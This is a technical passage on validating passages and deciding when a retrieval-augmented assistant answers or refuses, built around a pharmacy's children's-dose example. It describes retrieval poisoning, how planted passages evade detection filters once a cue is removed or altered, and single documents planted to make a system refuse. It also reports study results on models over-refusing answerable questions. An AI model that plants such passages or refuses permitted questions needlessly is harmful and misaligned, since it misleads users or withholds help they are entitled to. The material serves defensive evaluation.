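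To measure how much a filter depended on the cue, Kumar and Sahaym took planted passages published by the attack's inventors and removed only the cue. The search still retrieved 93% of them. They ran a filter by Cheng and colleagues on both versions. (It is also called RAGuard but is unrelated to the influence check.) In a second test, on medical text, they altered a different cue and ran a filter of their own. The miss rate is the share of planted passages that a filter lets through:

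| Filter and test passages | Miss rate at the filter's own threshold | Miss rate when 5% of honest passages are removed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' filter, cue present | 19.1% | 21.6% | 0.953 |
| Cheng and colleagues' filter, cue removed | 76.3% | 79.6% | 0.758 |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter, cue present | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter, cue altered | 98.6% | 32.1% | 0.953 |

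The filter by Cheng and colleagues got worse at both ranking and classifying passages. Its AUROC, which measures only the order of the scores, fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Choosing a new threshold would not have fixed this, because the filter had lost much of its ability to rank planted passages above legitimate ones.

The filter built by Kumar and Sahaym failed differently. Its AUROC was still 0.953, yet at its own threshold it let through almost every planted passage. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a filter removes every passage with a suspicion score above 0.5:

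| | Planted passages | Honest passages | Planted passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 | 3 of 3 |
| Cue altered | 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 | 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 | 0 of 3 |

Every planted passage still scores higher than every other passage, so the AUROC is 1 in both rows. But the planted passages' scores have dropped below the threshold, so the filter catches none of them. A threshold of 0.15 would catch all three.

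A builder can set a new threshold using legitimate passages alone, by choosing what share of them the system can lose. For the real filter, accepting a 5% loss would have cut the miss rate from 98.6% to 32.1%. In a variant of the same test, a cautious version of this fix cut the miss rate only from 98.3% to 75.0% and removed about 1.5 percentage points more of the legitimate passages.

Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge several limits. They evaluated 40 questions per collection, and each collection had 21,000 to 34,000 documents, while comparable research uses millions. They used one retriever and no reranker. They rebuilt most of the filters themselves and generated most of the planted passages from published templates, although they tested Cheng and colleagues' filter on the original passages. Their cue measurements indicate which collections make detection look too easy, but often don't predict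 how well a particular filter will work. They recommend no defence of their own, because an attack designed to beat their filter got 97.7% of its passages through.

### When one passage can silence the system

Strict refusal rules protect users from wrong answers, but an attacker can exploit them to block correct ones. Suppose the pharmacy had the current leaflet and its assistant refused to answer whenever two passages disagreed about a dose. Anyone able to upload a document with a different dose could stop the assistant from answering that question, even if the generator would otherwise have given the correct dose.

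*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that adding a single document can make a RAG system refuse to answer a particular question. The refusal appears to result from a lack of information or a safety concern. A business might use this attack to keep bad reviews out of an automated summary. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) treats research on such attacks as separate from research on attacks meant to produce wrong answers.

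A refusal triggered by a planted passage is hard to notice because it looks like an ordinary refusal and contains no claim that anyone could check. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable to this attack, probably because they refuse more readily.

A filter that works can still leave a system with no passages to answer from. Kumar and Sahaym tested the published code of a filter called TrustRAG on 100 questions. The search had returned only planted passages for 86 of them, and the filter left no passages for 84 questions. This prevented wrong answers, but a system that answers only from approved passages would have to refuse those questions. Searching further down the ranking for replacements could recover some of the answers.

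*PRA-RAG* (2026) points out that a system could reduce an attack's success rate by refusing every question, so it requires a defence to maintain a minimum accuracy. A pharmacy should count refusals provoked by an attack as successful attacks, even though they are usually less dangerous than a wrong dose.

RobustRAG limits the damage by leaving "I don't know" replies out of the count. If one of the five passages about Everest provoked such a reply, the vote would still be 4–0. When the method guarantees a correct answer, the guarantee also covers passages written to provoke a refusal.

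Source checks can resolve many of the remaining conflicts, as long as they run before the system compares passages. If an unsigned upload contradicts an approved leaflet, the system should set the upload aside and answer from the leaflet. If two approved documents disagree, it should refuse to answer and alert a pharmacist. Someone should also review the uploads that the system sets aside, because one might be a genuine correction.

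### Screening passage D

Passage D is the only one of the pharmacy's five passages that might still reach the generator. The screen has to distinguish it from a genuine leaflet, so it helps to compare D with the current leaflet as it would look if it were the only passage left:

| Check | Passage D | Current leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual text | Ordinary dosing advice | Ordinary dosing advice |
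| Contradiction | No other passage to compare | No other passage to compare |
| Influence | Removing it leaves no dose | Removing it leaves no dose |
| Separate answers | Wins the vote 1–0 | Wins the vote 1–0 |
| Source | No known issuer | Approved issuer, added from a pharmacist's account |

Only the source check tells them apart.

D's missing provenance is better evidence than its wording because the person who wrote D controlled the wording completely and could easily make a wrong dose sound exactly like a right one. Only a pharmacist's account can grant approval, so the writer could not have added it without access to such an account.

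The pharmacy can keep holding D without deciding whether it is an attack or an honest mistake. The assistant then has no passage that gives a dose.

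## Deciding whether the remaining passages are enough, and refusing when they are not

With D on hold, the pharmacy's assistant has no passages left, so it cannot answer the parent from its collection. In most cases, the earlier checks leave a few valid passages that answer part of the question, and the system has to decide whether that is enough.

### What counts as sufficient context

Joren and colleagues treat all the retrieved passages together as the context *C* for a question *Q*. They call *C* sufficient if and only if some answer *A′* to *Q* would be plausible given the information in *C*. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location. Unlike an entailment model, which tests whether a text supports a particular proposed answer, a sufficiency check needs no proposed answer, so it can run before the generator writes anything.

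Joren and colleagues give examples of two-step and ambiguous cases:

| Question | What the passages state | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother was born in New York | No |
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother is Alice, and all of Alice's children were born in New York | Yes |
| What sport does Mia play? | Mia from New York plays basketball, and Mia from California plays volleyball | Yes |
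| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris | No, because there is also a Paris in Texas |
| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris and took the train from there to Marseille | Yes |

A two-step answer may combine facts from several passages, but every link has to be in the text. The first row fails because nothing in the passages connects Bob's birthplace to his mother's.

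The passages about Mia are sufficient because they contain the answer for both people named Mia, even though it is still unclear which one the user means. Similarly, a paracetamol leaflet that lists a dose for each age group is sufficient for a question about "a small child", even before the parent gives the child's age.

False context can also be sufficient, as D's wrong dose would have been, so a sufficiency check can't replace a check on dates or sources.

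### How well a model can judge sufficiency

Joren and colleagues automated the check by prompting a language model to label whether the context was sufficient to answer each question. They compared the labels with human ones on 115 deliberately hard cases, where the context often named the right person or thing without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time when the prompt included one worked example, and 87% without the example. FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating tasks, agreed 88% of the time.

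With only 115 cases, an observed accuracy of 93% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 87% and 96%. The published figures imply that Gemini accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient contexts and rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. A "sufficient" label is less reliable when fewer searches return sufficient context. If only a fifth of searches did, about a quarter of the contexts that Gemini accepted at these error rates would be insufficient.

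FLAMe can't process long contexts at once, so Joren and colleagues split them into pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepted the whole context as sufficient if any piece was. This method fails when an answer needs two facts that are in different pieces.

### What generators do when the context is insufficient

Without a separate check, only the generator can abstain, and retrieval can make it do so less often. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this decline is welcome, because retrieval supplied answers that the models lacked.

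The harm is clearer in the number of wrong answers. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two members of the same team, reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Questions that a search fails to cover may also be harder, so the passages may not explain the whole increase.

The leading models still gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think that most of these answers came from the models' training. Other questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could easily be correct. Sometimes the context supplied part of the answer and the model's training supplied the rest. For example, one question was about which role the star of *Claudine's Return* had played in *Married... with Children*. The context listed actresses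 but not their roles in the series. Some contexts rated insufficient were probably sufficient, because the rater makes mistakes.

Retrieval can also help a model recognise that it lacks an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, running some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. For 300 of the questions, the answer appeared only in wiki pages written after the collection's cut-off date. A single search that returned five passages significantly increased correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations.

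This result is compatible with the earlier one because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only on questions that the collection could not answer. The passages may also have contained clues that the answer was missing. For example, a list of leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour suggests that the collection doesn't cover copper armour. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with correct abstention, so a builder can't rely on a newer or larger model to solve the problem.

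### The context-or-nothing rule

Under the strict form of the context-or-nothing rule, the system answers only when the validated passages are sufficient, and otherwise refuses for lack of evidence. Ordinary software can enforce part of this rule by not calling the generator when the passages fail the sufficiency check.

The argument for the strict rule is that someone can trace every answer to an approved document and correct any error there. A dose from the model's memory has no date or issuer, so the pharmacy can't run any of its domain checks on it. The rule also exposes gaps in the collection that a fluent answer from memory would hide.

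The argument against the strict rule is that it causes false refusals, because it would require models to refuse questions they could answer correctly without any passages. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that models often refused such questions when given only irrelevant passages.

The number of good answers the rule prevents depends on the check that enforces it. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran 557 questions twice, first with a full index of Wikipedia and then with the passages that contained the answer removed. In one version, a language model graded the retrieved passages, and the search tool reported a failure if none passed. When the small model Qwen3-8B did the searching, the tool reported at least one failure for 61% of the unanswerable questions in one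 set and 71% in the other, but also for 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A strict rule with this grader would miss about a third of the unanswerable questions and interfere with about a third of the answerable ones.

Builders can relax the rule in three ways.

The system may **answer from the model's memory** if it tells the user that no document in the collection supports the answer. In tests by Chandradevan and colleagues, when the answer was missing from the index, Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly about 41% of the time and gave a wrong or hedged answer about 51% of the time. They scored answers by matching text, which overstates the errors, but the risk is still far too high for questions about doses. A label doesn't make a wrong dose safer, and a worried parent may overlook it. Labelled answers are better suited to general background, such as what a type of medicine does.

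**Asking a clarifying question** makes sense when the user has the missing fact. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the correct rule, which requires two years of service, and says yes without learning that the worker has been employed for only fourteen months. Baidya proposes that the system ask when the user's reply could fill the gap and abstain otherwise.

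Language models are poor at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining. Three RAG designs without special training chose correctly only 34% to 38% of the time, and the best of them identified 13.3% of the questions that called for abstention. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task identified 58.1%. A pharmacy system can use a fixed rule for part of the choice, such as asking for a missing age when the dose depends on it.

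**Searching again** with different wording may find a passage that the first search missed. This seems the safest of the three options because it takes little extra work and keeps the answer within the collection, but repeated searching also has a drawback.

### How repeated searching weakens abstention

Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two further rounds of retrieval when they judged the first passages insufficient. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, while correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations. Accuracy had little room to improve because the first search had already found the target passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention. Rewriting the query and reranking the results reduced it for all 12 models tested. This fits the earlier finding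 that better ranking places the most convincing wrong passages at the top.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search when it no longer improves the result. Half of the paper's 1,188 questions have no definite answer because they ask about future events, rest on a false premise, or leave out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the user means. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the others from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the model o4-mini could make up to 19 searches, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven, while its abstention kept getting worse.

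Xie and colleagues suggest that the cause is that people mostly write down what is known and seldom mention that something is unknown. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. The six models tested abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the evidence indicated this, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. Each further search is therefore likely to add more passages that seem to support an answer.

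They also tried four remedies, with these average results for six models:

| Remedy | Correct answers | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have the model judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add documents stating that the answer is unknown | 70.9% | 53.8% |

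The first three remedies raised abstention by at least ten points and lowered accuracy by less than two. The models still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

GPT-4o-mini abstained less often after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, so an assistant that has just explained a pharmacy's opening hours might be less likely to abstain when asked about a dose. To prevent this, the sufficiency rater should receive only the current question, any facts the user has supplied and the passages.

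A reasonable compromise is to allow one more search for the missing fact. The new passages should go through every earlier check, and the separate rater should then decide whether the set is enough. If it is still not enough, the system should refuse.

### Weighing a wrong answer against a refusal

How cautious the system should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the answer would be right, *C_w* the cost of a wrong answer and *C_r* the cost of a refusal. A right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is (1 − *p*)*C_w*, so answering is better than refusing when

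$$(1-p)\,C_w<C_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

If the penalty is 1 for a refusal and 20 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is a probability *p* of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 that the answer is correct. At that threshold, answering 100 questions would produce five wrong answers and a total penalty of 100, the same as refusing them all. If *p* were 0.90, the ten wrong answers would bring a penalty of 200, twice that of refusing.

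How harmful a wrong answer is compared with a refusal depends on the question. A wrong answer about opening hours might be only twice as harmful as a refusal, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The harm of a refusal also depends on what happens afterward. If a pharmacist is at the counter, that harm might be 0.2 instead of 1, and the threshold for a dose rises to 0.99. At night, with nobody to ask, it might be 4, which lowers the threshold to 0.80. The pharmacy should make refusals at night less harmful by giving the parent an out-of-hours number, rather than accept more wrong doses.

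The same arithmetic can show when to ask a clarifying question. Suppose the current leaflet is in the collection but the parent hasn't given the child's age. A guess at the right dose would be correct with probability 0.6, and knowing the age would raise this to 0.99. If asking costs 0.2, the choices compare as follows:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Refuse | 1 |
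| Ask for the age, then answer | 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.4 |

The rule uses the probability that the answer is right, not the probability that the context is sufficient. In the test by Joren and colleagues, 93.5% of the contexts that Gemini labelled sufficient were sufficient. If a generator is right 97% of the time with sufficient context and 40% of the time without it, the probability of a right answer after a "sufficient" label is 0.935 × 0.97 + 0.065 × 0.40, or about 0.93. That is below the threshold of 0.95, so the system needs further evidence before it gives a dose.

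### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues get some of that evidence from the generator's confidence. Their method, selective generation, combines confidence with the sufficiency label:

1. **Rate the context.** FLAMe labels it sufficient or insufficient.
2. **Measure the generator's confidence.** For open models, the system samples 20 answers and has the model judge repeatedly whether they are correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, it asks for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities.
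3. **Combine the two signals.** A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, estimates the risk that the answer is wrong.
4. **Compare the result with a threshold.** The system gives the answer if the estimated risk is low enough and abstains otherwise.

Written as the probability of a right answer, the combined score has the form

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\text{confidence}+b\,\text{sufficient}+c)}}$$

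where "sufficient" is 1 or 0. Suppose training gives *a* = 4, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = −2.5, and the model's confidence is 0.9. With sufficient context, the exponent term in brackets is 2.6 and *p* is about 0.93. With insufficient context, it is 1.1 and *p* is 0.75. A threshold of 0.9 would allow the first answer and block the second, while the pharmacy's threshold of 0.95 would block both.

Joren and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions answered, and the accuracy of those answers. At most levels of coverage, combining the sufficiency label with confidence gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions with the best scores. On MuSiQue, where the same model was seldom right, the label added nothing. The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know", but these models still gave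 wrong answers more often than they abstained.

A model's confidence can be least reliable when the search has failed. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. They scored it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On English questions, a Llama model scored 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.026 when one of the ten was replaced with a passage containing the answer. On Chinese questions, a Qwen model scored 0.250, 0.261 and 0.078 under the same three conditions. The builder should therefore include failed searches in the data used to fit the regression.

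Selective generation is also less strict than the context-or-nothing rule, because the system can answer despite an "insufficient" label if the model is confident enough. This helps a general assistant, which would otherwise withhold correct answers that the model gives from memory. For questions about doses, a pharmacy should require a "sufficient" label first and then use the combined score to decide whether to answer.

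### Instructing the model to refuse

A simpler approach is to tell the generator to abstain when the passages don't contain the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tests this approach with the GRAB-RAG benchmark, which gives three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions but varies the quality of the passages. In the "missing" condition, none of the five passages contains the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one of the five gives a false answer. For example, one altered passage names Anne Archer, instead of Tami Lynn, as the singer of a song.

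When told to abstain if the passages were not enough, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. But they answered an average of 41.6% of those with misleading evidence, ranging from 13.6% for one model on HotpotQA to 74.3% for another on Natural Questions. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63% repeated the false name or number.

By the definition of sufficient context, the models that repeated the false answer had made no mistake about sufficiency. The misleading passage did contain a plausible answer. Setiawan also tested a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and two checks that compared the passages with the model's memory:

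| Method | Questions answered with misleading evidence | Correct answers lost with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the passages are not enough | 41.6% | 0% (the baseline for this column) |
| Reason about sufficiency before deciding | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The conflict check has the model answer a second time without passages. If the two answers differ and the model's stated confidence in the second answer is at least 50 out of 100, the system abstains. This caught most of the misleading passages but also rejected half of the correct answers. The entailment check compares the answer from memory with each passage and abstains if any passage contradicts it. It rejected fewer correct answers, but it fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

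Both checks are a poor fit for a pharmacy. When a regulator revises a dose, the new leaflet will conflict with the old dose the model learned, so the system would refuse to answer just when the collection is more up to date than the model. Setiawan presents the checks as ways to study the problem, not as methods for a live system.

Missing evidence is also harder to recognise in longer contexts. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro groups of whole Wikipedia pages and told it to report when the answer was not there. When no page in a group was marked as relevant, it still gave a false answer 54.3% of the time, and including up to eight examples in the prompt did not significantly improve this. Some of these groups may have contained the answer on an unmarked page, and the model is now old. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models abstained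 when part of a passage was missing, but they often invented an answer if the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to be enough.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models can also identify why they should refuse. They took questions that strong models could answer and altered the question or the passages to introduce one of six defects:

- **Ambiguity:** "the company" could mean either of two companies.
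- **Contradiction:** the passages give two different revenue figures.
- **Missing information:** the name of the chief executive is absent.
- **False premise:** the question concerns a division that the company does not have.
- **Wrong level of detail:** the question asks for a city's average income, but the passages give only two people's salaries.
- **No factual answer:** the question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passages give only their sizes.

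A refusal counted as accurate only if the model gave the right reason, so the accuracy figures understate how often the models refused. Models often chose "missing information" when the real problem was something else. Among the leading models, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%.

A model that refuses often may still refuse the wrong questions. With a single document, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training helped more. Versions of the open model OLMo-2 trained on pairs of better and worse replies refused more accurately than versions trained only on example replies. Muhamed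 and colleagues created the defects artificially, so real documents may be harder or easier to judge.

### Whether newer models refuse when the search fails

Chandradevan and colleagues tested newer models on questions whose answers they had removed from the index. They compared an ordinary search with three ways of encouraging abstention. In the first, the system prompt told the model to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence. In the second, the search tool replied that it had found no reliable results, instead of returning passages. In the third, the tool's message also suggested a different search or the answer "unknown". The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over two question sets and rounded:

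| Model | Ordinary search | System prompt | Tool reports failure | Tool also suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |

A failure message from the search tool worked far better than an instruction in the system prompt at getting the first three models to abstain. This weakens Baidya's conclusion that only training can get a model to abstain when it should. But Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the test, almost always tried to answer from memory despite the failure message. The system prompt worked better for them, but they still abstained on at most about a fifth of the questions.

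The researchers found that a system should withhold unreliable passages instead of adding a warning to them. On average, Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5 abstained 21% of the time with an ordinary search and 24% when a low-confidence warning preceded the passages. They abstained 70% of the time when the tool returned only a code for "no result" and 76% when it returned an explanation of the failure. The researchers triggered these failure messages themselves because they knew which questions had no answer in the index. A real system has to detect those questions, so its results would be worse.

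A pharmacy therefore can't rely on its generator to refuse, especially if the generator is a strong model. When the sufficiency check fails, the software should send the user a prepared refusal without calling the generator.

### Wording the refusal

A refusal can itself contain a false claim. In *DeclineCraft*, one question was how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer, four, was not in the collection. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with extended reasoning, replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model treats missing information as proof that something doesn't exist. Without retrieval, turning on extended reasoning reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, mostly because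 they denied the premise instead of replying that they didn't know the answer.

The reply should describe only the limits of the collection. If the pharmacy's collection has no current guidance on a dose for children, the system can truthfully say "I don't have current guidance on this." Saying "there is no recommended dose for children" would be false and might lead a parent to improvise.

The right wording also depends on why the system can't answer. Since models often give the wrong reason, the software should choose the wording according to which check failed:

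| Why the system can't answer | What the reply should do |
|---|---|
| No valid passage contains the fact | Name the missing fact and say who can supply it |
| The answer depends on a detail the user hasn't given | Ask for that detail |
| Two approved documents disagree | Say that they disagree and refer the user to a pharmacist |
| The question assumes something that an approved passage contradicts | Correct the assumption and cite the passage |
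| The request is harmful | Say that the assistant can't help with it for safety reasons, without blaming missing evidence |

The parent's question belongs in the first row. Asking for the child's age would not help yet, because the collection has no valid dose for any child. The assistant could reply:

> I can't give you a paracetamol dose for your child because I don't have the current children's dosing guidance. Please speak to our pharmacist before giving any. Tell them your child's age and weight, and any medicines your child has had today, including cold remedies. If you think your child may already have had too much paracetamol, get urgent medical help now, even if your child seems well.

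The first sentence gives the reason, and the second tells the parent whom to ask. The request for details helps the pharmacist catch the risk of a double dose. The last sentence is there because a parent who asks about a dose may already have given one. The pharmacy should have a pharmacist approve this text in advance and add its phone numbers, including one for nights.

The reply does not include the dose from the withdrawn guidance, even as background, because a parent in a hurry might use it. The software should also notify a pharmacist that the current children's leaflet is missing.

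## Testing the checks together

The pharmacy's assistant was right to refuse the parent's question, but an assistant that refused every question would also have refused it. A builder has to run the whole system on many questions, including ones it should answer, to find out whether the checks work.

### Building the test set

Test questions should come from real users where possible. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 491 questions from the logs of working systems. A new system has no logs, so its builder may have to generate questions. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) had one language model write a question about a randomly chosen passage and another write the answer, then discarded pairs that failed automated tests, such as whether the passage alone supports an answer.

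Questions generated this way always have an answer in the collection, so they can't test refusals. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) also warns of bias when the question generator and the system under test use the same vector database and similar retrievers. A pharmacist should therefore add questions that customers ask but the collection doesn't cover.

Each question then needs several fixed sets of passages. Because the question stays the same, as in Setiawan's benchmark, a consistent change in the answer must come from the passages. For the question "How much paracetamol can I give my four-year-old?", the sets could be:

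| Set | Passages | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The current children's leaflet | The leaflet's dose |
| Partly good | The current leaflet, the ibuprofen leaflet and the storage instructions | The leaflet's dose |
| Missing | The ibuprofen leaflet and the storage instructions | Refusal for missing evidence |
| Misleading | The same two, plus an unapproved copy of the leaflet with a false dose | Refusal for missing evidence |
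| Unsafe | The same two, plus the withdrawn guidance | Refusal for missing evidence |

Someone has to read the "good" passages to confirm that they contain the answer. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o questions with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The model had answered 74 of the questions correctly from memory. It got 42 of those wrong when given three false passages, but it also got 28 wrong when given three supposedly correct passages selected by an automatic search. Without the "good" set for comparison, the false passages would have seemed to cause all 42 errors instead of about 14.

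The builder should also run each question without passages, to see what the model already knows. *LIT-RAGBench* went further and checked that a model could not answer its questions from memory.

Harmful requests need separate tests, because the system should refuse them whatever the passages contain. In at least one set, the passages must include the harmful answer, as in the test by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, so that missing information can't explain a refusal. Any planted passages should be newly written, because published ones can contain a cue that makes them too easy to detect.

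Fixed passages bypass the search, so the builder also has to run every question through the live system. Kim et al. propose a measure of how much of the collection such a test exercises:

$$\text{chunk coverage}=\frac{\text{passages retrieved at least once}}{\text{passages in the collection}}$$

If every question retrieves the same three passages from a collection of 100, coverage is 3%, however good the answers are. The builder can raise it by listing the passages no question has retrieved and writing questions about them. On clinical and financial collections, this approach reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as choosing questions at random, and it found distinct retrieval faults earlier. Coverage doesn't show whether the search returned the right passages, and some passages may not be worth testing. A pharmacy's tests should at least retrieve every current dosing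 passage.

### Four measures and a worked example

Four measures describe the results:

- **Wrong answers among those given:** the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers.
- **Share of questions answered:** the number of answers divided by the number of questions.
- **False refusals:** the share of answerable questions that the system refuses.
- **Missed dangerous passages:** the share of retrieved dangerous passages that reach the generator.

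No single measure is enough, since refusing every question removes all wrong answers and answering every question removes all false refusals.

Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions, and the collection can answer 700 of them. The generator gets 10% of the answerable questions and all of the unanswerable ones wrong. Without checks, it gives 70 + 300 = 370 wrong answers.

If the system now adds checks that stop 80% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly stop 10% of the answerable ones, 60 of the 300 unanswerable questions get through and receive wrong answers. Of the 700 answerable questions, 630 get through and 63 receive wrong answers. In total, the system gives 690 answers, of which 123 are wrong, and refuses 310 questions, of which 70 were answerable.

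The table compares this with a case where the checks and the generator are the same but the collection can answer 900 of the questions:

| | 700 answerable, no checks | 700 answerable, checks | 900 answerable, no checks | 900 answerable, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 690 | 1,000 | 830 |
| Wrong answers | 370 (37.0%) | 123 (17.8%) | 190 (19.0%) | 101 (12.2%) |
| Correct answers | 630 | 567 | 810 | 729 |
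| Refusals | 0 | 310 | 0 | 170 |
| Needless refusals | 0 | 70 | 0 | 90 |

In the first case, the checks prevent 247 wrong answers and lose 63 correct ones. In the second, they prevent 89 and lose 81, and more than half of the refusals are needless. By the earlier rule for weighing wrong answers against refusals, the checks in the second case are still clearly worthwhile for doses, but barely worthwhile if a wrong answer is only twice as bad as a refusal.

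The builder therefore has to measure the mix of questions by drawing a random sample from the live system and having someone check which ones the collection can answer. A benchmark's mix can't replace this measurement. In *EnterpriseRAG*, the passages lack the answer in 227 of 983 cases (23%), but only 12 of those cases occurred naturally. Miao and colleagues created the rest because real ones were rare. Those 12 made up 2.5% of the 486 natural cases in the benchmark. If only 2.5% of the pharmacy's questions were unanswerable, about 83% of the refusals in the example would be needless.

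### Why error rates do not simply multiply

Suppose two successive checks each miss 20% of the unanswerable questions. Multiplying the rates suggests that only 4% get past both, or 12 out of 300. That holds only if the checks' errors are independent. If each check has miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation *r*, the probability that both miss is

$$m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

With *r* = 0.6, 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of the questions get past both checks, or about 41 out of 300. If both checks miss exactly the same 60 questions, all 60 get through.

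Checks that rely on language models are likely to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) estimates how often a majority vote would be wrong among three judges that each err 15% of the time. The rate rises from about 6% if their errors are independent to 11.4% with an assumed correlation of 0.6. A fixed rule that compares dates probably shares fewer errors with a language model than a second language model would.

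False refusals add up across checks. Two checks that each wrongly stop 10% of answerable questions will together stop 19% if their errors are independent. An earlier check also changes what a later one receives. For example, removing the withdrawn guidance made the unsigned upload look like sufficient evidence. The builder should measure the whole system, then switch off one check at a time to see what each contributes.

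Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, ran this kind of test on a system that answers staff questions at an X-ray research facility. In one of the system's checks, a second model reviews the draft answer. Removing this check raised unsupported claims from 7.7% to 11.4%. A test of completeness alone would have missed the check's benefit, because the share of essential facts in the answers rose by only 0.4 points without it.

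These figures are uncertain because they come from only 19 questions. Removing the step that searches again after a weak draft lowered the share of essential facts by 6.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 21.4 points to a gain of 6.2. Even with all 50 questions, Sainju and colleagues could not show that their complete system (70.3%) was better than a plain one with keyword search (63.8%). Only one of the 50 questions was unanswerable, so the test provided almost no evidence about refusals.

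Detecting rare failures takes a large test set. If a system stops all 50 dangerous passages in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take a test of about 300 dangerous passages, with all of them stopped.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A builder with hundreds of answers to mark will probably use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes bias the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the bias with

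$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

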